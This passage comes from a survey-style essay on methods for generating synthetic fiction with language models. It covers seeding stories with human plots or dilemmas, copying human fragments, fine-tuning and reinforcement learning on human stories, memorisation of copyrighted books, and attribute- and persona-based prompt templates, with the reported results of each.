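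A beat-by-beat summary preserves the letter and its destruction but probably loses Huck's mistaken reasoning, which is in the narration. Adding a good and supportive companion changes the scene further, because the companion would presumably tell Huck that slavery is wrong and that he isn't damned. Huck would then tear up the letter on sound advice, and there would be much less to disagree about. The author could keep the companion silent, but a friend who says nothing while a boy agonises is hardly supportive. Giving the companion the town's beliefs would preserve Huck's isolation, but the companion would no longer be good.

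The companion could also make the story morally harder. Earlier in the novel, Huck turns away armed slave-hunters by letting them think there is smallpox on the raft. If the companion must be both honest and kind, the two requirements conflict in this scene, because a truthful answer would give Jim up. A generator that kept this conflict would have a better moral problem than most model-written stories contain. But it could just as easily have the men leave before they ask the companion anything, and a brief that only requires the companion to behave well gives it no reason to choose the harder version. Nobody seems to have checked which version the Hyperstition retelling uses.

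Human plots can also have tidy endings. At the end of Twain's novel, Jim turns out to have been free for two months, because his owner freed him in her will. A generator that follows the plot faithfully will reproduce this ending.

### From handwritten dilemmas to written instructions

An alternative is to seed the moral problem and have the model invent the events. Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, needed hundreds of short scenarios in which neither of two actions was clearly better, to survey the choices of 28 models. Models of the time wrote poor scenarios unaided, with little variety, so the researchers wrote 100 by hand, ten for each of ten moral rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not deceive". For each new scenario, they put five randomly chosen examples for one rule in the prompt and had OpenAI's text-davinci-003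 write another. This is called stochastic few-shot prompting because the prompt contains a few examples drawn at random.

There are 252 ways to draw five examples from ten, so two calls for the same rule will rarely use the same set. But they share half their examples on average, so the prompt doesn't change much. The model wrote 2,000 scenarios, and the researchers kept 680 after removing duplicates, muddled cases and cases that weren't ambiguous.

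Some of the scenarios that survived were not dilemmas. One handwritten example is: a friend with a gambling addiction is about to lose all their money, and you can protect them by freezing their account, but only by restricting their freedom. In one of the generated scenarios, a friend offers to write your final paper for a fee. This is a temptation rather than a dilemma, since few people would struggle to say what the student should do. The wording of the prompt may be partly responsible, because it asked for a detail that made breaking the rule more attractive, and that detail need not be a moral reason. Paid annotators judged whether one action was clearly better in a separate set of easy scenarios, but the researchers relied on their own reading to decide whether the difficult ones were ambiguous.

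The evidence on variety is also discouraging. Scherrer and colleagues list a lack of diversity among their study's limitations, and their vocabulary counts support this. The ambiguous scenarios use 3,277 different words. The easy ones, which GPT-4 wrote in batches of 25 without examples, use 3,980, even though they contain about a quarter less text, judging by average lengths. The comparison is imperfect because the generators differed and the researchers automatically filtered near-duplicates out of the easy set, but it gives no sign that the random draw produced unusual variety.

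By 2025, researchers could often do without handwritten examples. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) used only instructions, which told the models to include several people with conflicting interests, add constraints such as law, time or loyalty, and avoid an obviously correct answer. Three models wrote 600 dilemmas, and the researchers selected 60, though that may have been all they needed. *MoReBench* (2025) starts from an existing scenario, keeps its setting and roles, and has a model make the choice harder with divided loyalties, time pressure and missing information. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) still put five examples in the prompt, but mainly to get a concise, uniform format. That study also required filtering an existing collection of dilemmas by hand, which removed one about donating flowers to a hospital.

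Novels can supply the dilemmas as well. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, had a model extract conflicts from four classic novels, including *Les Misérables*, and write each one as a premise P and two duties, D₁ and D₂, in formal logic. A solver, which is a program that tests whether statements can all be true together, then checked three conditions:

- P and D₁ can both hold
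- P and D₂ can both hold
- P, D₁ and D₂ cannot all hold

Either duty can then be met, but no compromise meets both. Of 185 candidates, 156 passed.

The nurse premise passes if P is "correcting the chart will put the old man on the street", D₁ is "the chart must be correct", and D₂ is "he must have somewhere to sleep". In the flat version, the hostel place makes P false, so both duties can be met. A developer could therefore catch this kind of repair by running the same check on the finished story, although De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues used it only on the starting dilemmas.

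The check treats every duty as absolute, a large limitation that the researchers acknowledge. It would accept a choice between saving a life and keeping a promise to water a neighbour's plants as a dilemma, provided nobody could do both. It also tests a model's translation of the scene into logic, so a bad translation can pass.

### Stories assembled from human fragments

All of these methods leave the wording to the generator. In *Frankentext*, Pham, Russell and colleagues (2025) instead had models copy most of the wording from books. They gave models a writing prompt and 1,500 paragraphs, drawn at random from almost as many books, and asked for a story of about 500 words with 90 per cent of its text copied verbatim. The model selects paragraphs, orders them and writes the text that connects them. It then makes up to three rounds of small edits to fix contradictions, pronouns and grammar.

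The results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, over 100 prompts, include a useful comparison with passages that the model was free to ignore:

| Human passages in the prompt | Text copied | Distinct stories among three | LLM judge's score (1 to 7) | Judged coherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.76 | 3.18 | 100% |
| 1,500 relevant ones, copying not required | 0.63% | 1.56 | 3.46 | 99% |
| 1,500 random ones, copying required | 75% | 2.74 | 4.21 | 81% |
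| 5,000 random ones, copying required | 79% | 2.78 | 5.13 | 85% |

When Gemini was given 1,500 human passages but did not have to use them, it wrote much as it would have without them. The comparison changes two things at once, because the optional passages were also chosen for relevance, which may have pulled the stories towards the obvious. Still, the result suggests that good prose in the prompt does not by itself improve the story's prose.

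Compulsory copying raised the number of distinct stories for all five models in the study. But that measure is easy to do well on, and Pham and colleagues found that random strings of words did equally well. The judge's scores are better evidence because the random strings scored a point lower on them. GPT-5 got the highest score, 5.88, but only 42 per cent of its stories were coherent.

Three human readers compared 20 pairs of stories, each pair with one story written with the fragments and one without. They preferred the fragment stories for language, by 0.65 points out of seven, and for overall interest, by 0.53. The gain for plot was only 0.20, which could easily be chance, so the borrowed sentences seem to have helped the prose more than the story. They certainly changed the style. In one story, about an alien disguised as a baby, the infants declare independence from naptime in the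 language of the American founders. The stories written without fragments were repetitive in their choice of names, using "Elara" 113 times.

Nobody measured moral ambiguity in these stories. But the share of copied text fell by nearly 10 per cent in the second half, which is worrying because it means the generator was writing more of its own words as it approached the ending, where neat resolutions happen.

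Cost also limits the method. A Gemini story cost about 81 cents with fragments and less than one cent without, so 40,000 stories would cost roughly $33,000 instead of $340. The fragments came from the pirated books in Books3, which brings back the copyright problem synthetic stories were meant to avoid. Pham and colleagues recommend using public-domain, openly licensed or volunteered text instead. If three quarters of the tokens come from human writing, a developer may prefer to train on human books directly.

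### Copied surfaces and repaired dilemmas

Suppose a developer seeds the night nurse story with the plot of *Huckleberry Finn*. The nurse drafts a report on her colleague, feels relieved, remembers the colleague sitting up with a dying patient, and deletes the draft. She goes home believing she is a bad nurse. The events match Twain's, but the moral problem has changed. The law Huck breaks is evil, while the rule the nurse breaks protects patients, so her choice is more open to dispute than his. A plot that was morally difficult in its original setting may also become easy in a new one. A prompt that fixes the sequence of events and has the generator change the details leaves the difficulty of the new moral problem to chance.

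Example passages have a different weakness. If the developer supplies a human story that stops before the decision, the generator can copy that ending but miss the reason for it. It might end a story, in short sentences, with the nurse's hand on the supervisor's door, even though the previous three pages have made it plain that she should knock. The scenario about the final paper has the same fault, since it has two actions and a broken rule but no real conflict. None of these studies measures how often this happens in full-length stories.

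Repair is likely because models favour ways out of dilemmas, especially ways that a model wrote. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* added two options to each of its dilemmas, a compromise and a course of action that reframes the problem. On average, 15 language models chose one of the new options 41 per cent of the time when people had written them and 82 per cent when GPT-5 had. Human participants chose them at similar rates, 60 and 62 per cent. The human and GPT-5 options belonged to different dilemmas, which may explain some of the gap. But if the preference is real, an LLM judge asked to pick the best nurse story could favour the one with the hostel place.

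The seeds for ambiguous text also stop too early to prevent this. The dilemmas in *MoReBench* and *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* end with a question, but a story usually has to show what somebody did. A developer could extend the seed to cover the ending by specifying that no other bed turns up, that the nurse acts, and that someone loses something because of her choice. To test this, the developer could generate stories from the same premises with and without the extended seed, then have readers who don't know which is which write down their judgement of the nurse and their reasons.

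## Training the generator on human fiction

When Pham and colleagues put human passages in Gemini's prompt but let it ignore them, its prose hardly changed. The alternative is to train the generator on human stories, so that it needs no human text in the prompt.

### Working backwards from the story

Supervised fine-tuning needs requests paired with answers, and published stories come without requests. Developers get around this by building the pair backwards. They take a human story, have a language model write a request that the story could have answered, and train the generator to go from the request to the story. This is called instruction back-translation. StoryScope inferred prompts in the same way, but here the human text becomes the answer that the generator learns to give. (DivLM, a method for making a generator's stories more varied, also uses continued pretraining on creative writing,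 which needs no requests.)

In principle this should help with variety as well as style, because fine-tuning pushes the generator's probabilities towards the frequencies in the human text. A generator that fitted StoryScope's human stories perfectly would present its protagonists' choices as mixed just as often as those stories do. Preference tuning does not do this, because it favours whatever scores best. In practice the fit is far from perfect. Each request has only one human answer, so the training data never shows two authors treating the same premise differently.

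The amount of plot in the inferred request also affects what the generator learns. Suppose a human author had written the night nurse story, and in it the nurse keeps quiet and the old man is harmed by a treatment he didn't need. If the inferred request mentions only a nurse and a false entry, the generator has to learn to come up with the silence and the harm as well as the wording, but if the request summarises every event, it learns only how to tell them. It might then write well about any plot it is given, but still have the old man get a hostel place when the request doesn't specify an ending.

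### One author at a time

The best evidence from human readers comes from *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), which used very detailed requests. The researchers bought the complete works of 30 living authors as e-books and cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words. GPT-4o described what happens in each passage, in order. The researchers then fine-tuned 30 copies of GPT-4o, one per author, to write the original passage from its description and the author's name.

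For comparison, 28 writers from leading US creative writing programmes were paid $75 an excerpt to imitate 50 celebrated authors. They worked from 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and an outline of what should happen. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions without fine-tuning. No excerpt was longer than 450 words. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated readers then compared pairs of human and AI excerpts, without knowing which was which, and chose the better written or the one closer to the author's style. The writers never judged their own work.

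The study gives its results as odds ratios. If readers choose the AI excerpt with probability p, the odds for the AI excerpt are p/(1 − p) and the odds for the human one are the inverse, so the ratio between them is

OR = [p / (1 − p)]²

Squaring makes modest preferences look large, so the table also gives the share of comparisons that the AI excerpt won. The shares for prompting alone are calculated from the formula.

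| Readers and question | Prompting alone | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers, style | 0.16 (29%) | 8.16 (74%) |
| Trained writers, quality | 0.13 (27%) | 1.87 (58%) |
| General readers, style | 1.06 (51%) | 16.65 (80%) |
| General readers, quality | 1.82 (57%) | 5.42 (70%) |

Putting twenty sample passages in the prompt did not satisfy the trained writers, but fine-tuning reversed their preference. A program that identifies AI text flagged 97 per cent of the prompted excerpts and 3 per cent of the fine-tuned ones. Before fine-tuning, clichés accounted for about a sixth of the link between a high detector score and the trained writers' dislike. Afterwards, they accounted for almost none of it.

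The comparison between the two columns is imperfect because the first pools three models and 50 authors, while the second covers one model and 30 authors. The human writers may also have been weaker competition than they sound. Mirowski, Wedin and colleagues (2026) note in *Fabula*, a study of a writing tool, that writers see style imitation as a contrived task because they mostly want to find a voice of their own. Still, these problems are unlikely to explain a swing this large.

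The median cost of fine-tuning was $81 per author, including 100,000 words of output. Results were no better for authors with more text to train on.

We can learn little from these results about collections of stories. Each fine-tuned model wrote one excerpt, so nobody knows how much a second would have resembled it. The models also made few of the choices that make a story morally simple or complex, because the outline supplied the events and the excerpts were too short to need an ending. Thirty models fine-tuned on thirty authors would presumably vary more than thirty runs of one model, which makes them an attractive way to generate a corpus, but this is a guess.

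### Recalling other people's books

Fine-tuning of this kind can have the unwelcome side effect of making models reproduce text from copyrighted books. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) built almost the same training pairs, then gave the fine-tuned models plot summaries of passages from 81 copyrighted books left out of the fine-tuning. They sampled 100 answers for each passage and measured how much of each book appeared in matching runs of five or more words, excluding phrases already in the summary.

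GPT-4o without fine-tuning reproduced about 7 per cent of a book on average. After fine-tuning on Haruki Murakami's books alone, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1 reproduced an average of 49 per cent of books by other authors. A fine-tuned GPT-4o reproduced 69 per cent of *Coraline* in runs of at least 50 words. The 49 per cent average pools 100 attempts at every passage, and about three quarters of the matched words are in runs of five to nine words, so most single outputs would not be copies of anything.

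The models had learned these books in pretraining. The clearest evidence comes from Llama 3.1 405B, because its base version is public. The base model reproduced up to 92 per cent of a book, the assistant version 10 to 25 per cent, and the assistant version fine-tuned on Murakami 50 to 80 per cent. Assistant training had reduced how much the model reproduced without removing the books from it. That training is also the main suspected cause of flat fiction, so fine-tuning may both improve the prose and bring back the books by undoing its effects. Liu and colleagues did not test this idea.

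Training on out-of-copyright text doesn't prevent the generator from reproducing copyrighted books. Models fine-tuned on Virginia Woolf's novels reproduced about as much of *The Handmaid's Tale* as models fine-tuned on Murakami, while those fine-tuned on model-written stories reproduced very little. The researchers tested only very large models, so smaller generators may reproduce less.

Copied passages could end up in a developer's training set, and the trained model could learn them too. Chakrabarty and colleagues compared their excerpts with the originals and found little overlap. That check would miss much of the copying Liu and colleagues found, because their models often produced text from a different part of the book or from another author. A developer would have to check every generated story against a large library.

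The legal position is unsettled. Two American rulings accepted training on books as fair use partly because there was no evidence that the models reproduced those books, and Liu and colleagues have now provided some. Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that fine-tuning a model on one writer's books in order to imitate that writer should not count as fair use, even if no sentence is copied, because cheap imitations that readers prefer could take sales from the writer. This argument is probably weaker for stories used only to train another model, though the developer has still copied the books.

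### Six thousand old novels

Zierstek and colleagues train on about 6,000 public-domain books from Project Gutenberg, a free online library, to avoid using copyrighted text. They use whole books instead of short passages. A single request specifies very little of a 100,000-word book, so they add a plan, which they call a planning scaffold, between the request and the book.

They build the scaffold from the bottom up:

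1. A model divides each chapter into scenes, scores every scene from 0 to 100 on seven properties such as action, dialogue and pacing, and summarises it in short bullet points.
2. It combines the scenes into chapter summaries, with notes on the characters and the writing style.
3. From the chapters it works out the story arcs, the characters' roles, the rules of the fictional world, about 35 points of style and the general shape of the ending.
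4. It writes a request for the book. The pipeline draws the request's length, layout and even its spelling mistakes at random, because requests written without such controls came out too similar.

Training then runs in the opposite direction, with the generator learning to expand the request into a book plan, write the first chapter, and then plan and write each later chapter. The researchers started from a base model, the 14-billion-parameter Ministral 3, so that there would be fewer assistant habits to unlearn.

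This arrangement suits a book like *Huckleberry Finn* better than plot borrowing does, because the summary is only an intermediate step and the target is Twain's narration. The generator practises adding what summaries leave out, such as Huck's belief that he is sinning, which is a good reason to expect some moral depth to survive. But model-written plans make up about 39 per cent of the training tokens and also count towards the loss, so the generator learns planning partly from another language model.

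The evaluation is weaker than the method. Zierstek and colleagues evaluated a model from their own company, Pageshift Entertainment, using tests they designed and no human readers. They wrote 360 requests, two thirds for original fiction and the rest for fan fiction. They used a language model to extract facts from each first chapter, such as a character's goals or the questions left open, then applied fixed rules to determine whether the chapter passed each of seven tests.

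In the paper's headline comparison, the Pageshift model beat GPT-5.5 on all seven tests and Claude Opus 4.8 on four. The full results add DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6, and among all these models it came first on only three tests. Those three measure whether characters respond when something blocks their goal, whether background information arrives when the reader needs it, and whether a mystery stays open at the end of the chapter.

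The paper lists moral ambiguity among its motives, along with deception and unreliable narration, but none of its tests measures moral ambiguity. The closest is the test for an open mystery, which 32 per cent of the Pageshift chapters passed, against 7 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 6 per cent for Claude. But an open mystery need not be morally ambiguous. Detective novels leave a mystery open after one chapter, and most settle both the crime and the blame by the end. Another test may work against unreliable narration. It checks that readers can tell whose perspective they are getting, and it counts as failures passages where a character's belief is hard to distinguish from what the story asserts. Some unreliable narrators depend on that confusion.

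The researchers found one small hint about endings in the trained model. It is a feature, meaning a recurring pattern of internal activity, that appears around hard compromises and survival that involves loss. In 61 per cent of 64 tests, the feature raised the probability of words that fit such a story. The researchers did not look for it in the base model, so it may have been there before the training.

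Later chapters follow the chapter plan less closely. On a 0 to 100 scale of how well the text matched its plan, first chapters scored 73 and last chapters about 51, and very long outputs eventually collapsed into repetition. If a developer specifies that no other bed turns up for the old man, the story may no longer follow that condition by the chapter where it matters.

Nobody measured variety either. Zierstek and colleagues deliberately trained the model until its output had low entropy, meaning that most of the probability at each step falls on a few tokens. That could make stories generated from the same prompt more alike, however varied the 6,000 books are.

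Because the books are old, a generator trained on them may pick up their assumptions about race, women, class and empire. It may also pick up their narrators' habit of drawing morals, which developers don't want from human fiction. Some of the books' dilemmas depend on rules that few readers now accept, such as the idea that a broken engagement means ruin. Most of the company's requests are for modern stories, so the tests give some evidence that the planning transfers to new settings, but they don't measure whether the old attitudes transfer with it.

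### A human story in every group

Both methods so far train the generator to reproduce human text. *POLARIS* (Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues, 2026) instead uses human text as a strong competitor in reinforcement learning. The generator is Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, and the human text is 1,388 stories of up to 4,000 words from purchased anthologies. Gemini 3 Flash inferred a request from each story and wrote a reasoning trace to go before the story, because the generator reasons before it answers.

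The starting point is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common algorithm. The generator writes several stories for one request, and a judge scores them. Each story's advantage is the number of standard deviations its reward is above or below the group's average. Training makes stories with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. But the generator's own stories may get nearly the same score, which leaves little to learn from comparing them.

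Rajendhran and colleagues therefore add the original human story to each group of five. With μ and σ as the mean and standard deviation of the generator's five rewards, and r* as the reward of the human story, its advantage at training step t is

A* = αₜ (r* − μ) / (σ + ε), where αₜ = 0.4 × min(1, t/15)

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. The weight αₜ rises from 0 to 0.4 over the first 15 steps, so the human story has no influence at the start.

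Suppose the five rewards average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the human story gets 0.7. It is two standard deviations above the mean, so after the first 15 steps its advantage is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. A generated story with a reward of 0.6 has an advantage of 1. If the standard deviation is 0.02 instead, with the same mean, the human story's advantage rises to 4, while a generated story one standard deviation above the mean still has an advantage of 1. Training therefore pulls the generator towards human writing most strongly when the rewards for its own stories are closest together. If the judge scores a human story below the generator's average, training pushes the generator away from that story.

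The judge uses a rubric called Story Quality, with up to 100 points for strengths and up to 151 in deductions for faults, plus small adjustments. Gemini 3 Flash applied it during training, and GPT-5.4 applied it afterwards to stories written for 180 new requests.

| Version of the generator | All lengths | Requests for 8,000 to 12,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.5 | −11.8 |
| Plain fine-tuning on the human stories | −60.6 | −71.2 |
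| GRPO without the human story | 49.7 | 37.7 |
| GRPO with the human story | 52.1 | 44.1 |

Most of the improvement came from reinforcement learning with the rubric. The human story added 2.4 points overall and 6.4 on the longest requests. Rajendhran and colleagues trained each version only once, so a different random seed might have given a different gap. The 2.4-point gain in particular could easily be luck.

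Plain fine-tuning failed badly here, although it had worked well for single authors. The fine-tuned generator wrote more than twice the requested length, and its coherence fell from 7.7 to 2.7 on a separate 20-point scale. Several differences could explain the contrast. Chakrabarty and colleagues fine-tuned a much larger model on short passages by one writer, while this generator had to learn complete stories by 431 authors from fewer than 1,400 examples, each with an artificial reasoning trace attached. No experiment tests these differences separately, but a developer with a small model and few stories should not expect fine-tuning alone to work.

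Two people also rated 60 texts, written by three models for 20 prompts, without knowing which model wrote each one. With ties counted as half a win, the POLARIS model won 67.5 per cent of comparisons with the untrained generator and 51 per cent with a model three times its size. The raters liked its voice and commitment to an idea, but complained of heavy jargon and contradictory details. Some prompts asked for something other than a story, such as a wedding speech or the background to a software project. The raters never saw texts from the version trained without human stories, so it is unknown whether people would notice what those stories contributed.

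The results on memorisation are mixed. When the researchers gave the model 500 of its training requests, no output shared 20 consecutive tokens with the original story. When they also supplied the reasoning trace and the story's opening, about 17 per cent of outputs matched the original for 50 tokens or more, and a few reproduced all of the next 2,048. The researchers checked only for the training stories, not for other books that the model might have memorised in pretraining, as Liu and colleagues had found in larger models.

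Moral ambiguity barely figures in the reward. One item, worth 15 of the 100 points for strengths, covers theme, emotion and subtext together and mentions ambiguity in passing. The rubric does penalise stories that explain themselves too much, including those that repeat their lessons, but training reduced this problem only slightly. The average deduction for over-explanation fell from 7.3 points to 6.0, while the deduction for generic, templated language was nearly eliminated, falling from 4.3 to 0.4.

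Because the rubric scores one story at a time, it can't reward variety across a collection. The questions in StoryScope, which Rajendhran and colleagues all worked on too, would suit a test of whole collections. A developer could have each version of the generator write several stories for the same requests, then compare how much the stories differ from one another and how often they treat the protagonist's choices as morally mixed.

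## Personas, viewpoints and story attributes

A developer who can't train the generator on human fiction can still vary the prompt. The usual method is to write lists of characters, settings, conflicts, tones or required words, then have a program draw one item at random from each list and insert them into a fixed template. One of the lists often contains personas, or short descriptions of people.

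### From three random words to story templates

Eldan and Li used this method for *TinyStories* (2023), a collection of children's stories for training very small models. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the stories in words a three-year-old would know. The stories were still very repetitive when the temperature, a setting that gives less probable words a better chance, was raised. Eldan and Li therefore had a program pick a random verb, noun and adjective for each prompt, and the model had to use all three.

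The attraction of the method is that combinations multiply. If the lists have n₁, n₂, …, nₖ items, the number of different prompts is

T = n₁ × n₂ × … × nₖ

Choosing one word each from lists of 500 verbs, 500 nouns and 500 adjectives gives 125 million possible combinations. But varying the words did not stop the stories from sounding alike. *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* (Finke, Sreedhara and colleagues, 2025) found the phrase "once upon a time" in 59 per cent of them.

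Finke and colleagues built a successor, SimpleStories, with about two million stories in English and as many in Japanese. Their template specifies a theme such as betrayal, a topic such as secret societies, a style such as noir, and a narrative feature such as an unreliable narrator. The lists have 63, 48, 23 and 26 items, which makes about 1.8 million combinations. A third of the prompts also name a type of author to imitate, from a list of 23 that includes a pedant, a mother and "someone evil". To prevent identical openings, the template sets the part of speech and initial letter of the first word. This helped, at least with wording. The most common four-word phrase in SimpleStories, "took a deep breath", appears in 7.5 per cent of the stories.

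Asking for an attribute doesn't guarantee that the story will have it. Finke and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini 200 finished stories and asked it to identify items from the prompt behind each one. It picked the right topic 49 per cent of the time and the right narrative feature 15.5 per cent of the time, compared with about 2 and 4 per cent for random guessing. These figures probably understate how often the generator complied, because a story can contain several features, such as foreshadowing, dialogue and irony, but only the requested one counted as correct. Still, the gap suggests that the generator follows requests for a topic more reliably than requests for a narrative feature. This matters for moral ambiguity because the list of features includes the unreliable narrator and the anti-hero.

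### Three million fables

*TF1-EN-3M* (Nadăș, Dioșan and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to moral fables for children aged four to seven. Each prompt fills six slots: character, trait, setting, conflict, resolution and moral. For example, the slots might describe a greedy fox who loses its food to a trick in a dense forest, with the trickster exposed at the end and "Honesty is the best policy" as the moral. The template also specifies about 250 words, simple dialogue and an ending that connects clearly to the moral.

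Each slot has 100 options, so there are 100⁶, or a trillion, possible prompts. Three million random draws from a trillion would include only four or five repeats, and the researchers discarded any that occurred. But different prompts can still produce the same plot, with a fox in a forest in one fable and a hare on a farm in another. The table gives the average number of fables that share a combination when only some of the slots have to match.

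| Slots that must match | Possible combinations | Fables per combination |
|---|---|---|
| All six | 1,000,000,000,000 | 0.000003 |
| Conflict, resolution and moral | 1,000,000 | 3 |
| Conflict and moral | 10,000 | 300 |
| Moral only | 100 | 30,000 |

Even these figures assume that the generator responds differently to every option. If it ignores a slot with 100 options, that slot multiplies the number of prompts by 100 but adds no new plots.

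To choose a generator, Nadăș and colleagues had ten small open models write 100 fables each. A version of Llama 3.1 called Tulu 3 scored highest overall, but the researchers chose the standard Llama 3.1 8B Instruct because a judge placed 92 per cent of its fables in the right age group, compared with 71 per cent for Tulu 3. The three million fables cost $405.76, or about 13.5 cents per thousand.

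The reported diversity scores, a distinct-1 of 0.45 and a distinct-2 of 0.83, are averages for single fables. They show that a fable doesn't repeat itself much, but not how much the fables differ from one another. A sample of 10,000 fables contained 11,268 different words out of about 3.2 million, which gives a distinct-1 of 0.0035 for the whole sample. This doesn't prove the fables are alike, because a sample that large with a deliberately simple vocabulary would score low even if the stories varied.

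The researchers also searched 440 fables for near-duplicates, dividing the number of words that two fables share by the number that appear in either. They report a maximum below 0.01, which can't be right for single words. A typical fable has about 150 different words, so two fables would have to share fewer than three, and almost any two English stories share "the", "a", "and" and "to". Perhaps the check compared longer phrases. Either way, counting shared words can't detect a repeated plot. A keyword scan of 5,000 fables gives a better hint of sameness. It found friendship in 83 per cent of them, even though the morals came from a list of 100.

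A panel of three open models, two from IBM and one from LG, scored the 1,000 test fables for grammar, creativity, moral clarity and adherence to the prompt. Their scores for individual fables barely agreed (0 to 0.21, where 1 is perfect agreement). Their combined ranking of the ten models was close to the one produced by OpenAI's o4-mini, so the panel is probably more useful for choosing which model should write the stories than for selecting individual stories.

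Moral clarity here means how explicit and relevant the lesson is. Suppose a fable retells the night nurse premise with animals. A kind heron exaggerates an old badger's illness to the keeper of the warm burrow so that the badger can stay for the winter, and a feverish vole has to sleep outside. Nobody finds out. If the judges gave this fable 3 for moral clarity and 9 for everything else, it would average 7.5, slightly below the average for the weakest of the ten models (7.52). The criterion selects against stories with unstated lessons and stories with competing goods, because when kindness and fairness are both partly right, neither can serve as the moral.

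The effect on this dataset was probably small, because the researchers used the judges to compare models, not to filter the three million fables, and they required a moral in every prompt anyway. A developer who filtered stories with the same rubric would lose many ambiguous ones. Nadăș and colleagues concede that their scoring may overlook ambiguous fables with educational value, and suggest including ambiguous morals in future versions.

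### New scenery, same plot

*AI-generated stories favour stability over change* (Rettberg and Wigers, 2025), which Elkins cites, provides the clearest evidence that an attribute can change a story's surface without changing its plot. Rettberg and Wigers asked gpt-4o-mini for a 1,500-word "potential" story 50 times for each of 236 nationalities, changing only the nationality in the prompt.

The scenery changed a great deal, but the plot was usually the same small-town revival of local traditions. Norwegian stories had fjords and forest spirits, and 20 of the 50 were titled "The Whispering Pines", while 23 of the American stories had titles beginning with "The Last Train". Rettberg and Wigers point out that the usual plot is nearly the opposite of the best-known Norwegian folk tales, in which the hero Askeladden leaves home for good and wins by trickery.

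The generator also used the same plot for serious conflicts. Soldiers and injustice appear in the Palestinian stories, but characters respond with murals, vigils and festivals. In the Israeli stories, neighbours overcome their hostility through friendship and community projects. The generator moved towards reconciliation even though few subjects involve more competing claims.

The study used one small model and a very bare prompt, and its finding about plots comes from close reading of stories from four nationalities and samples from others. Rettberg and Wigers ask whether their prompt caused the similarity. A template that specified the conflict and the ending would leave the generator less room for its default plot.

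*CroCoSyn* (Escouflaire, 2026) varies more attributes. It contains 25,920 film synopses by small Llama and Mistral models, one for every combination of ten variables, including the genre, the period, the protagonist's gender, and the gender and nationality of an imaginary screenwriter. Synopses by "male" screenwriters favoured words such as "deadly" and "underworld", while those by "female" screenwriters favoured "mother" and "closer". In the action films, mercenaries were more often men and journalists more often women. The screenwriter persona therefore changed the text, partly by adding stereotypes. The results so far cover only words and characters, so it is unknown whether the persona also changed the plots, but the balanced design would make this easy to check.

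*SemEval-2026 Task 4* used several generators and varied the topics to reduce repetition. Each of its 1,900 examples needed one story that resembled a reference and another that resembled it less, which is hard to get from a generator that keeps producing the same story. The paper did not measure how much either change helped, but StoryScope's results suggest that using several generators adds only modest variety.

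### Personas as authors, characters and readers

A persona can describe a story's imagined author, one of its characters or its intended reader. Persona Hub (2024), by Ge and colleagues, made author personas popular by offering a billion of them for generating training data. Tulu 3 later used the collection to write training prompts for an open model.

Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan (2025), in *Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting*, tested whether personas make creative writing more varied. They paired 100 creative-writing prompts with 100 personas from Persona Hub. Each persona had a detailed version, such as a PR manager who knows about press releases for influencers, and a short one, such as "a PR manager". With DeepSeek-V3, a word-based diversity score rose from 3.15 without a persona to 3.23 with the short version and 3.26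 with the detailed one. Limiting the length of the answer, without a persona, raised it to 3.32. A measure of similarity in meaning did not change. With Llama 3.3 70B, the same diversity score fell slightly. Longer, more detailed prompts also tended to override the persona, so adding one to a template that already has six slots may have little effect.

The test may underrate personas, however, because the 100 answers being compared all responded to different prompts and so differed already. Personas have more to contribute when a developer runs one premise many times. Azad and Baten (2026), in *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse*, studied that case. Let κₘ be the average similarity between two model-written answers to the same prompt, and κₕ the average similarity between two human ones, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Their measure of variety is

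ρ = (1 − κₘ) / (1 − κₕ)

A model that is as varied as people has a ρ of 1. If human stories have an average similarity of 0.6 and a model's stories 0.7, ρ is (1 − 0.7)/(1 − 0.6), or 0.75. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash all scored below 1 on short stories, and a comparison of plot synopses gave the same result. Azad and Baten built 32 author profiles from every combination of high and low scores on five personality traits. They report that mixing such profiles or changing the temperature can move models towards human variety. Their tasks also included slogans and uses for everyday objects, so the result is encouraging but not specific to plots.

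Character personas affect morals more directly. A description of someone's job and hobbies doesn't specify their values, and the generator seems to fill these in with its own defaults. For *Breaking the Assistant Mold*, Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer (2026) created 1,000 characters with Persona Hub and another 1,000 by asking GPT-4o for them directly. The characters lived in ten settings, half of them fantastical. When asked about moral norms, such as whether lying is bad, characters in both groups agreed with nearly all of them.

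Qraitem and colleagues then kept a character's circumstances separate from their values. A program drew the job and background from one set of lists and the moral stance, which ranged from generous to self-interested, from another. A model then repaired implausible combinations. The resulting characters disagreed much more. But the test gave characters a moral stance and then asked them moral questions, which comes close to checking whether a model can repeat its instructions. It also involved no stories. Varied opinions across a cast don't necessarily create a dilemma. A nurse will struggle over a false chart if she cares about both honesty and the old man, but not if she sees nothing wrong with lying.

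A reader persona describes who the story is for. The TF1-EN-3M template specifies an age group, but the effect depended on the generator. With the same prompt, 92 per cent of Llama's fables fell in the target group, compared with 34 per cent of those by another model, Aya. Specifying an adult reader who dislikes being told what to think might make the generator less likely to state a moral, but this is a guess.

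### One event, several tellers

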